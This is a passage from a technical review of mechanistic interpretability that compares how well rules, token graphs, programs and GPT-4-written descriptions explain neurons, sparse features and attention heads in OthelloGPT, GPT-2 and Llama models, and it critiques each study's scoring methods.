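Zhang also fitted a random forest to each feature to find out whether the trees were too weak or the vocabulary too poor. A random forest trains many trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. Zhang's forests had 100 trees of depth up to ten and used the same 700 facts. A person can't read a forest as a rule, but its score shows roughly how well the facts can predict the feature.

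Zhang called a feature simple if both the single tree and the forest scored above 0.90, as they did for 70.9% of transcoder features and 70.3% of SAE features. If only the forest passed, Zhang called the feature complex but explainable (13.3% of transcoder features and 7.7% of SAE features). If both failed (13.1% and 20.0%), Zhang attributed the failure to the vocabulary. In the few remaining cases only the single tree passed, usually because the forest had overfitted to a small number of examples.

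Zhang concludes that the vocabulary is the main bottleneck. The SAE figures fit this, but the transcoder figures don't, since slightly more transcoder features needed a forest than failed with both a single tree and a forest. There is also a discrepancy with the layer-by-layer results. Zhang counts 85.4% of the SAE features in layers 0 to 4 as simple, meaning that a single tree scores above 0.90, but in the table above only 59% of the same group have such a tree. Zhang calls the score behind the 85.4% "generalization F1", so it may come from different test data. By the scores in the table, half of all SAE features fail at 0.90, and the forest comparison doesn't show how many of those fail because the vocabulary lacks a fact they need.

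A forest can also fail when the vocabulary is complete. Suppose an artificial feature is on when an odd number of 12 independent facts are true, and each fact is true half the time. Even if the vocabulary includes all 12, a path that tests only ten of them leaves the odds at fifty-fifty. Each tree then does no better than chance, and averaging a hundred trees doesn't help. The failure of both models is therefore weaker evidence of a missing fact than a small tree succeeding once that fact is added, which Zhang didn't test.

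Features in the middle category may not need a forest. Zhang inspected five layer-4 features by hand, and the clearest case for a forest was a feature on which the tree scored 0.889 and the forest 1.000. Zhang attributes the gap to the feature requiring four or more facts at once, but a tree of depth ten can easily represent a four-part AND. The feature was on in only 50 examples, so the more likely cause is the search used to build the tree, which picks one fact at a time.

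### Which features the model needs

Zhang then removed the least active transcoder features in each layer until accuracy fell below 99.5%, or below that transcoder's original accuracy. This left 291 features in layer 0, 205 in layer 1, 743 in layer 2, 301 in layer 3, 265 in layer 4 and 800 in layer 5.

In layer 0, all 150 features with an F1 above 0.99 are among the 291 that remain. In layer 5, only 2 of the 53 are among the 800 that remain. The model still plays legal moves at the target rate without the other 51, so the near-perfect rules in the last layer mostly describe features that seldom fire and hardly affect accuracy. However, 494 of the 800 have an F1 above 0.90. The totals of 291 and 800 aren't true minimums. A feature that fires rarely might decide a few rare positions, and removing it would barely change an average over all positions.

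Zhang also ran six interventions to check that features with good rules affect the predictions. In layer 0, one feature is active when the latest move was to square 32 and another when it was to square 18. Zhang swapped their activations after a move to 32. The probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.

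The changes to the board were less complete. Zhang zeroed nine layer-4 features related to an opponent's disc on square 8. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. The probability of moves that are legal only with the disc fell from 25.68% to 21.84%, so most of it remained. The same intervention in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. In another test, removing a layer-1 feature with a rule eight tests deep improved the model's predictions in one position, raising the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%.

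All six interventions used the same 32-move game, and Zhang describes them as case studies. They show that particular features with good rules can have large, specific effects, but not how often this happens. They reveal little about features without good rules, since Zhang didn't intervene on those.

### Do mixed neurons explain the lower scores?

Zhang puts the ceiling for trees fitted to raw neurons at an R² of about 0.8, whereas some sparse features reach an F1 above 0.99. Zhang concludes that the ceiling is largely due to polysemantic neurons. If so, the first of the four causes would account for much of what the trees leave unexplained. But the comparison can't support that conclusion, because nearly everything else differed between the two cases.

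| | Singh and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 8×8 | 6×6 |
| Units | Raw neurons | Transcoder and SAE features |
| Vocabulary | 320 facts | About 700 facts |
| Maximum tree depth | 4 | 10 |
| Positions | As they occur in games | Equal numbers with the feature on and off |
| Main score | R² | F1 |

As with the invented "return" neuron, the change of score alone could produce the gap. Imagine a unit with one meaning and a perfect rule, so that its F1 is 1. It is on for a share p of positions, and when it is on, its activation has mean m and variance s². A rule that predicts one number for "on" and another for "off" then has

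R² = (1 − p)m² / [(1 − p)m² + s²]

If the unit is on for 5% of positions and its strength is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then m = 0.5, s² = 1/12 and R² = 0.74, even though nothing about the unit is polysemantic. One of Zhang's features is similar. The rule "at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves" predicts when it is active with an F1 of 0.959, but doesn't predict that its activation climbs from 0.9 to 11.0 over the last few moves of a game.

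The F1 scores of the on/off trees that Singh and colleagues fitted would have been a closer comparison. The decisive experiment would be to fit the same trees, with the same facts, sampling and score, to the 512 raw neurons in each layer of Zhang's model. Without that baseline, mixing remains a plausible cause of failure, but nobody has measured how much it contributes in Othello.

### Why the two studies disagree about depth

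Singh and colleagues found their rule-like neurons mainly in layers 5 and 6 of eight, while Zhang's sparse features look most rule-like in layer 0, at least by the strict mark. Part of the disagreement comes from the numbering, because layer 5 is the last layer in Zhang's model and corresponds to layer 7 in the larger model. Singh and colleagues left layer 7 out of their replacement tests because it seemed to clean up the final output and didn't fit simple rules. In both studies, the last layer is hard to describe.

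The rest probably has to do with how neurons and learned features divide up the same information. Early layers deal with simple facts, such as whether a square is blank, which depends only on whether someone has played there. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note, traces this to attention heads in layer 0 that pass earlier moves along. But a simple fact doesn't need its own neuron. Singh and colleagues suggest that many neurons each contribute a little to building up the board in layers 0 to 4. A sparse dictionary can collect such a fact into one feature. One of Zhang's layer-0 features is active exactly when neither square 22 nor square 27 has been played. The smaller vocabulary could also express this, as "both squares are empty", so a gap in that vocabulary wouldn't explain why an early raw neuron failed to match it.

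In late layers, learned features can be harder to describe with short rules than raw neurons. A raw neuron that detects one line of discs needs about three facts, but a learned feature may combine all the lines that lead to the same move. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on a six-layer Othello model and found many features in its last MLP layer that mean "a move to this square is legal". On a 6×6 board, a corner can become legal through 12 different lines, in three directions with one to four trapped discs in each. A tree that checks the directions in turn can need 16 tests on a single path, one for the empty corner and five along each direction, which is more than a tree of depth ten allows.

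The same feature would need only one test if the list included the fact "this corner is legal". Zhang's vocabulary covers the number of legal moves and how they are spread over the board, but apparently has no separate fact for each square. Adding 32 such facts, one for every square outside the centre, would be an easy way to measure how much of the decline with depth comes from the vocabulary.

A longer list of yes/no facts might still miss some structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built the Othello model's board directions from a set of vectors for squares, another set for colours, and a matrix that combines the two. They suggest that the separate directions may be projections of a more structured representation. If so, a neuron that uses this shared structure could have a short description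 in terms of squares and colours but a very long one as a list of yes/no facts.

### How the model flips discs

Flipping looks ideally suited to rules because its condition is exact. Maar had seen neurons that seemed to follow such rules. For example, neuron 1411 in layer 1 appears to respond when a disc lands on F5, G6 or H7 and traps a line of discs that ends at C2. He hypothesised that the model flips discs with many neurons of this kind. Each rule specified the square at the far end of the line, a direction, and a number of trapped discs from one to six.

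Across 10,000 games, Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation was more than 0.17 higher when the rule was true. He chose 0.17 because the model's nonlinear function, GELU, is a smoothed ReLU that dips to about −0.17, so a larger difference suggests that the neuron is on when the rule holds.

He then tested whether the matched neurons alone could reproduce a layer's effect on a probe that classifies whether each disc has just flipped. For each move, he kept the neurons assigned to the rules that were true and set the layer's other neurons to their averages. He then checked whether the probe gave the same result as with the full layer, using only the discs whose classification the layer normally changes. Keeping the matched neurons did no better than setting every neuron in the layer to its average, except in later layers, where he averaged far fewer neurons because so many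 matched a rule.

The evidence is mild partly because Maar may have matched the wrong neurons to his rules. A difference of 0.17 is a loose criterion, and he later wrote that he should have tried some randomly chosen rules before running the full experiment. He had thoroughly checked one example, neuron 1411, which worked. He also says the code may have a bug. And a neuron can follow a rule without being sufficient for the flip, if the layer needs other neurons to complete or correct its computation. The result could therefore reflect either a distributed computation or a poorly chosen list of neurons.

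Maar had more success with the attention layers. Most of the model's attention heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's, and they give less weight to moves further back. Their patterns hardly change from game to game. He proposed that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, with extra weight on moves at which the disc flipped, and called this the "previous color circuit". In one of his examples, the model had the wrong colour for D3 at move 18. The attention layer corrected this at move 19 by drawing on move 16, when D3 had flipped.

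To measure how much this circuit explains, Maar reduced the attention layers' input to the directions for whether each disc is mine, yours or just flipped, plus the average of the stream. Over 64,000 games, the attention output computed from this reduced input gave the same colour as the real output 81.8% of the time, ignoring empty squares. The "flipped" direction alone gave 76.8%. Some combinations of layer, move and square reached 97%. Maar considers the circuit a rough approximation of something more complicated.

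Copying colours forward is closer to a weighted vote over past moves than to a rule. The model must also detect new flips, and it may do that with a rule over learned features. He et al. traced one flip in their smaller model to three features, one for each of the last three moves, which had landed in a line. The MLP in layer 1 combined these features like an AND and marked the middle disc as flipped. They traced this in a single position and don't claim that the model handles every flip this way.

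Singh and colleagues cite Maar's flip circuits as an example of computation that isn't rule-based. But the mechanism he found is in attention heads, so it doesn't explain what the 1,135 undescribed neurons in layer 5 do. In another experiment, Maar removed everything that layers 1 to 6 had written to the current token's stream, except what reached it through the last attention layer. The model's top prediction was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally. A neuron in layer 5 may therefore affect the next move mainly through that attention layer. If so, a test of what the neuron adds directly to a move's score would miss most of its effect.

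## Formal rules and programs fitted to parts of language models

To fit formal rules to a language model, researchers must first choose which facts the rules can mention, because there is no complete list of facts about English text like the one for an Othello board. They have used hand-labelled concepts, exact tokens, learned features, anything a Python program can compute from the text, and yes/no tests proposed by another language model. They have also fitted rules to different parts of language models, only some of which are neurons.

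### Neurons described by labelled concepts and exact tokens

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas that are true of the inputs that switch a neuron on. Their text model, which predates the widespread use of transformers, is a recurrent network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of the 1,024 neurons in its last hidden layer, they studied those that were on for at least 5% of 10,000 sentence pairs.

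The vocabulary covers which of the 2,000 most common words and which parts of speech appear in each sentence, and how many words the two sentences share. The search scores every single concept, keeps the ten best, extends each by one more concept with AND, OR or NOT, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. The score is intersection over union (IoU):

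IoU = (inputs where the formula holds and the neuron is on) / (inputs where the formula holds, the neuron is on, or both)

For any one neuron, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an F1 of 0.7 corresponds to an IoU of 0.54.

Longer formulas fit better, but still poorly. Mu and Andreas ran the same search on 512 units of an image classifier, using 1,105 labelled concepts such as "water". The average IoU rose from 0.059 for formulas with one concept to 0.099 for formulas with ten, then levelled off. An IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of 0.18. For the text neurons, the score was still rising beyond 30 concepts, but a formula that long is hardly compact.

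In their main text, Mu and Andreas discuss formulas for seven text neurons, with up to about five concepts each. Neuron 39 responds to "nobody" in the second sentence, with a few exceptions, and has an IoU of 0.465. Only neuron 473 scores above 0.54, at 0.586, and they labelled it "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and no "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody" in the second, which is true of almost any pair. If a formula always holds, its IoU is the share of inputs on which the neuron is on, so neuron 473 probably scores well because it is on for most inputs.

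Some of the simpler formulas predicted the model's mistakes. Given a sentence about three women preparing a meal, the model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" followed from it. When Mu and Andreas changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction", although the correct answer was "neither". More generally, the better a short formula fitted a text neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was on (a correlation of −0.60). Mu and Andreas argue that rules about individual words are too simple for the task, so neurons that follow them are shortcuts. In the image model, the correlation was positive (0.31), so a good formula isn't generally a sign of a bad neuron.

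A gap in the labels can make a simple unit look strange. One image unit received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because it seemed to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, objected that such formulas describe only a unit's highest activations, and proposed a separate formula for each range of activations. The objection applies mainly to image units, because Mu and Andreas counted an image unit as on only in the top 0.5% of its activations across inputs, but counted a text neuron as on at any activation above zero. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the method's search may miss the best formula because it keeps only the best few candidates at each step.

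In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used exact tokens instead of labelled concepts to describe each of the 18,432 neurons in a six-layer transformer. The model's activation function discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, so its neurons are probably easier to describe than a typical model's.

For each neuron, Foote and colleagues took the 20 passages that activate it most, using ten to build the description and ten to test it. In each building passage, they found the token with the highest activation and added the tokens before it, one by one, until the activation reached half its original value. They then replaced each added token with padding to see which mattered. A small language model suggested substitutes for the important tokens, and they kept a substitute if the activation stayed above half.

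The result is a graph in which each path is a sequence of tokens ending in one that activates the neuron. Each path works like an AND of its tokens, and the graph works like an OR of its paths. The graph for one polysemantic neuron has three separate parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

The table gives the average scores in each layer. It also includes a simple baseline, which lists without context the tokens on which the neuron fired in the ten building passages.

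| Layer | Graph precision | Graph recall | Graph F1 | Token list F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Precision falls by 0.29 between the first and last layers, and recall falls by 0.16. So in late layers the graphs mostly err by predicting activity where the neuron is inactive, which suggests they miss part of the context it needs. Foote and colleagues found that late neurons need longer contexts and often respond to abstract concepts that many tokens can express. They also suspect that ten passages are too few to cover such a neuron. The scores don't separate the decline caused by the small sample from the decline caused by the graphs' reliance on exact tokens.

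One neuron fires on many unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a sequence that has already appeared in the text. One line of plain English can describe this rule, but a graph of exact tokens needs a separate path for every repeated sequence, so the graph would do badly on new text.

The scores may also overstate how well the graphs describe the neuron. All the test passages come from the 20 that activate the neuron most, and a token counts as activating it only above half the neuron's maximum, so the test hardly measures weaker activity. The graph that people read is also simpler than the one that makes the predictions, because Foote and colleagues leave out the placeholders for positions where any token will match.

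### Features and attention patterns in attention heads

An attention layer contains several heads. In models like GPT-2, for each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and copies information from them in proportion to the weights. The head computes a score s for each of these tokens. A token's weight is its e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all these tokens, so the weights add up to 1.

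In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE on the output of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. They then fitted rules to a sample of 100 features per head. The rules describe the input using 24,576 features learned by another SAE on the residual stream. In the first layer, these features correspond closely to single tokens, so a person can read the rules there as statements about words.

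The rules come from the model's weights. For each feature of a head's output, the weights give every input feature a value score, which measures how much copying it would raise the output feature. They also give every pair of input features an attention score, which measures how strongly a token with one feature attends to a token with the other. Friedman and colleagues describe three types of rule:

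- A skip-gram rule requires two things in order. One feature is on at "then" if "If" appeared earlier.
- An absence rule adds an exception. One feature is on at the "com" in a web address after "://", but "twitter" in the text suppresses it.
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

Absence and counting rules are possible because attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose that e^s is 2 for the token a head needs and adds up to 2 over all the others. The needed token gets a weight of 2/4 = 0.5. If we add a distracting token with e^s = 4, the weight falls to 2/8 = 0.25, and the feature may switch off even if the new token contributes nothing. "Twitter" seems to work this way, because its value score is almost zero (−0.007) but it draws more attention than "://". Without the distracting token, n copies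 of the needed token get a total weight of 2n/(2n + 2), which is 0.5 for one copy, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. A feature that needs a weight of 0.6 would therefore be on only if the token appears at least twice.

There are about 604 million possible pairs of input features, so Friedman and colleagues shortlisted 10,000 for each output feature. They took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 partners with the highest attention scores. They ranked these pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much each pair affected the output feature on a small set of examples. They then described each output feature as an OR of its top-ranked pairs. Ranking by effect reached higher recall with fewer pairs, but at lower precision.

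The paper's main result is that about 100 skip-gram rules can describe most features well. Features in higher layers have lower F1 scores and need more pairs. A list of 100 pairs is far longer than an Othello tree of depth four, which has at most 16 endpoints. In later layers, each item in a pair is also a learned feature that needs its own description.

The test was easier than ordinary text because it used equal numbers of positions where the feature was most active and random positions where it was off. Friedman and colleagues point out that random text rarely contains near misses, so the test may not catch a rule that is too broad. The scored rules also leave out absence and counting, although exceptions are common. Many features have a distractor, a word that lowers the feature's activation. The paper's abstract reports distractors for more than a quarter of first-layer features, while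 its introduction says more than a third. Across all layers, Friedman and colleagues found distractors for most features. They confirmed the effect for first-layer features by adding the distracting word to real examples, which lowered the feature's activation.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) described the heads' attention patterns instead of features of their output. They covered all 1,664 heads in BERT-base, GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. For each head, they gave another language model a summary of the head's strongest attention weights on simple children's stories and asked it for a Python program that would reproduce those weights from the text alone. The program could use standard tools for grammar, so its vocabulary was not limited to a fixed list. They then gave the language model the program's best and worst results, had it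 revise the program once, and kept the better version.

They next tried every program in a model's library on every head. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. This step raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. The main text gives higher averages for the best programs, 0.69 in GPT-2 and 0.74 in TinyLlama, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The main text also gives an average of 0.79 for Llama-3B.

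The score is a version of IoU for weights, which divides the sum of the smaller of each pair of real and predicted weights by the sum of the larger. Because both sets of weights add up to 1 for every token, it depends only on their average overlap m:

IoU = m / (2 − m)

An IoU of 0.69 therefore means that about 82% of the predicted attention is in the right place. If a head always puts 82% of its attention on the first token of the text, a program that puts all its attention there would score 0.69, even though it misses everything else the head does. The best programs for many heads do mostly attend to the first token. Hayes and colleagues note that some heads usually attend to the first token and only occasionally do something else. The occasional behaviour may be the useful part of what these heads do.

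To test this, they replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the best-fitting heads. Each head still determined what information was copied, and the program controlled only where it came from. They report that replacing the patterns in a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of as little as 16% across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. Perplexity measures prediction error and is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. The test used the same kind of stories that the programs were written from. Programs from a wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced, so the choice of program matters.

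Deleting the heads is a more informative comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did more damage than replacing them with programs at every level tested, but in TinyLlama the two did equal damage until about a quarter of the heads had gone. On six question-answering tests, all four models could have 30–40% of their heads replaced without a significant loss. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs capture the function of these heads almost completely. The evidence doesn't support this for GPT-2 or TinyLlama, because deleting the same heads gave nearly the same results on these tests until about half of GPT-2's heads, or a third of TinyLlama's, had gone. Each test also had only 200 questions, so the standard error of each accuracy score is up to about 3.5 percentage points, which could hide a modest loss.

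### Rules for when removing a unit changes an answer

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) fits rules that separate the problems a model gets right from those it gets wrong. It uses these rules to guide a search for units that affect the model's answers, then tries to fit a separate rule to each unit it finds. The paper calls these units neurons, but each is one coordinate of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. Every neuron in the layer can contribute to every coordinate, so a rule for a coordinate isn't a rule for any one neuron.

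The MechaRule method replaces a group of coordinates in one layer with their average values and estimates the share of answers that change. If that share is clearly below 20%, it discards the group. Otherwise, it splits the group in half and repeats the test until it reaches single coordinates. On arithmetic problems with numbers below 300, it found 135 influential coordinates in Qwen2-7B, 40 in Qwen2-1.5B and 310 in GPT-J-6B.

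In one check on Qwen2-7B, the search found 120 of the 160 coordinates whose removal made enough correct answers wrong, using about 2% as many ablations as testing each coordinate separately. These included all 48 that changed at least half the answers. But the search found only 11 of the 168 coordinates whose removal made enough wrong answers right. Its list of influential coordinates is incomplete because the effect of removing one can disappear when many others are removed with it.

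Sovrano and colleagues then fitted a rule to predict which problems' answers would change when a coordinate was removed. The rules are built from tests such as "the first operand is divisible by 3" and "the result is between 175 and 200". Some tests were written by hand, and a language model proposed others after comparing correct and incorrect answers. A rule is an OR of clauses, and a clause stays only if it improves the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the rule's yes/no predictions and the actual outcomes. To pass, a rule needs an MCC of at least 0.70 and must apply to at least 0.5% of the relevant problems.

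| Model | Correct answers before removal | Influential coordinates | Rule passes on held-out problems | Rule passes on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 (84%) | 41 (30%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 (30%) | 10 (25%) |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 (37%) | 224 (72%) |

For the last column, Sovrano and colleagues chose the clauses and scored the rule on the same problems. This would normally make it easier for a rule to pass, but the count for Qwen2-7B drops from 114 to 41. The share for that model therefore depends heavily on which problems are used for scoring, and 84% is not a stable estimate.

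The number of coordinates for which rules were found also depends on the replacement value. In Qwen2-7B, it fell from 135 to 50 when the replacement was the value closest to the coordinate's average among those the coordinate had taken.

They also tried HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, and includes cases where the words the sentences share are misleading. They found rules for 29 coordinates in Qwen2-7B, of which 23 passed on held-out examples, and for 26 in Qwen2-1.5B, of which 24 passed. Qwen2-7B answered only 61.5% of the examples correctly, and Qwen2-1.5B only 32.3%.

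A rule of this kind describes when a coordinate matters, not when it is active. A coordinate could have about the same value on every problem and still matter only when two possible answers have nearly equal scores. The rule would then describe which problems produce these near-ties, and the coordinate's activation would have no pattern to describe.

### Why the shares don't carry over

Of these five studies, only Foote and colleagues' concerns hidden neurons in a transformer language model.

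| Study | Unit | Vocabulary | Size limit | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Andreas | Neurons in a recurrent text model | Words, parts of speech, shared words | A set maximum length, tested beyond 30 concepts | IoU | No share of neurons; average fit still rising beyond 30 concepts |
| Foote and colleagues | All 18,432 neurons in a six-layer transformer | Exact tokens | None set; each graph comes from ten passages | F1 | Average of 0.68 in layer 0 and 0.37 in layer 5 |
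| Friedman and colleagues | Learned features of attention heads in GPT-2 small | Pairs of other learned features | About 100 pairs for the main result | Precision, recall and F1 on balanced samples | Most features, with a worse fit in higher layers |
| Hayes and colleagues | Attention patterns of 1,664 heads | Anything Python can compute from the text | None set; one program per head | IoU of attention weights | Main-text averages of 0.69 to 0.79 in three models |
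| Sovrano and colleagues | Influential MLP-output coordinates | Hand-written and model-proposed tests | None set; each clause must improve the score | MCC of at least 0.70 | 30% to 84% of those found for arithmetic, on held-out problems |

Differences in scoring alone make the figures hard to compare. For example, the original one-clause rule for the invented "return" neuron has an F1 of 0.89, an IoU of 0.80, an MCC of 0.77 and an R² of 0.50.

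The shares also have different denominators. Sovrano and colleagues' 12 successful rules in Qwen2-1.5B are 30% of the 40 influential coordinates, but about 0.03% of the 43,008 candidates the search began with. Nobody tried to fit rules to the candidates outside those 40, so most of them might have equally short rules. Foote and colleagues averaged over every neuron in a layer, whether or not it affected the output.

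Token graphs for neurons and skip-gram rules for attention features both get worse in later layers, but Hayes and colleagues found that programs fit attention heads in GPT-2's later layers better than those in its earlier layers.

A neuron can also be much harder to describe than the attention heads that supply its input. Suppose six heads each follow a one-line program that detects a different independent fact, and a neuron in the next MLP layer adds up the results. By the earlier calculation for sums, a depth-four tree fitted to that neuron falls short of the 0.7 mark.

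The same problem arises between neurons and output coordinates. If one neuron is on for A or B and another only for B, a coordinate that subtracts the second from the first can track A alone, provided that A and B never occur together. If two neurons each respond to a different property and their outputs add up in the same coordinate, that coordinate mixes the two properties. A researcher could therefore find short rules for most of a layer's output coordinates but few of its neurons, or the other way round.

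## Natural-language descriptions scored across every neuron

A description in English can mention far more than any list of yes/no facts, so it might fit a neuron that no short rule over board squares or exact tokens can capture. But English is also vague, so two people may disagree about which phrases are "related to deadlines", even though both can check whether "F3 is mine" holds. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI addressed this by having a language model interpret the descriptions, which also made it practical to score one for every neuron in a model.

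### How one neuron gets a score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the procedure in *Automated Interpretability*. For each neuron, the researchers took the 20 passages out of 50,000 that activated it most. GPT-4 received these passages with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote a short description. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

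The invented "return" neuron from earlier had activations of 8, 6, 4 and 2 in four Go programs, 4 in a Python program, and 0 on three other inputs. If the description is "the word 'return' in Go programs" and the simulator predicts 10 for the Go programs and 0 for everything else, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.71. If the description is instead "the word 'return' in program code, especially Go" and the simulator now predicts 8 for the Python program, the correlation rises to 0.83.

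Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 5 and 4 score the same as predictions of 10 and 8. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance that the predictions explain after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to an R² of 0.64, slightly below the 0.7 that Singh and colleagues required of their Othello trees.

The two marks also apply to very different samples. The Othello positions came from ordinary games, while half of the passages used for a typical GPT-4 score strongly activate the neuron. OpenAI therefore claims only that, according to GPT-4, descriptions scoring 0.8 "account for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior".

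Bills and colleagues also had a stricter test, which measures whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones inside GPT-2:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much the model's predictions change when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(average) is how much they change when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. The score is 1 if the simulation leaves the predictions unchanged and 0 if it does no better than using the average. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

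### The scores in GPT-2 XL

OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons and reported that over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700. These counts are about 0.3% and 0.6% of all the neurons.

Most neurons scored far below this mark. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an average score of 0.151 for the GPT-2 descriptions, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the variance. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 in layer 10, and found that scores fell in deeper layers and fell sharply for larger models. OpenAI suggested that larger models might score worse because later layers are harder to explain.

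A neuron may score low because it has no short description, because GPT-4 missed one that exists, or because the simulator misapplied a good one. GPT-4's descriptions were at least part of the problem, since OpenAI found that people wrote better ones. Scores also improved when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

One experiment suggests that the choice of unit also mattered. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in layer 10, each a combination of many neurons, and repeatedly adjusted each direction to fit its description better. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the single neurons. So GPT-4 could describe and simulate some units in that layer well. The comparison favours the directions, though, because the procedure optimised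 them for the score, while the neurons were fixed.

### Llama's neurons and a trained simulator

In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $0.046 per neuron. They wrote one description for each neuron's positive activations and another for its negative ones, because the neurons are gated. The two descriptions can be related. For example, one neuron activates most positively on text about eastern places, such as the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest.

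Instead of asking for one description, they generated 25 and kept the one with the highest score. The candidates for a single neuron can vary enormously. Five early candidates for neuron 8,883 in layer 31 included these:

| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
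| Mentions of stability or reliability | 0.08 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

If the researchers had sampled only the last candidate, this neuron would have looked impossible to describe. Across 2,000 neurons, the average best score kept rising as they sampled more candidates, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

They compared their method with a human expert, one of the authors, on 100 randomly chosen neurons. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. But the automatic method made 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert wrote an average of three descriptions and spent under four minutes on each neuron.

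The simulator was also a version of Llama that Choi and colleagues had trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones. When they used a larger Llama model without this training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, so they seem to be at least as good as quick human ones by this measure, but the absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that training can teach a simulator patterns linking descriptions to activations that a person wouldn't recognise.

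It is tempting to read the rise from 0.15 to 0.61 as progress in describing neurons, but nearly everything differs between the two figures.

| | Bills and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model described | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Unit described | A neuron | The positive or negative activations of a neuron |
| Scoring passages | 5 with strong activations, 5 random | 20 with strong activations, 5 random |
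| Simulator | GPT-4 with instructions | Llama-3.1-8B trained for the task |
| Average score | 0.151 | 0.61 on 100 sampled neurons |

Changing only the simulator changed the average Llama score by 0.23, half the gap between the two studies. Because scores depend so much on the simulator, the higher scores in Llama don't refute the earlier finding that larger models are harder to describe. Testing that finding would require using the same descriptions, passages and simulator for models of several sizes.

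An average score also doesn't measure the share of neurons that are well described. Scores in Llama fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise, and in layers 14 to 18 and 30 to 31 they form two clusters. If the average in such a layer is near 0.6, few of its neurons may have scores close to that. A pass mark placed between the two clusters would be less arbitrary than one that splits a single broad cluster. The clusters may reflect two kinds of neuron, but a simulator that handles some kinds of description much better than others could produce the same pattern.

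### What a score above 0.8 can miss

Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 GPT-2 neurons chosen at random from those scoring at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. Precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50, and the average F1 was 0.56.

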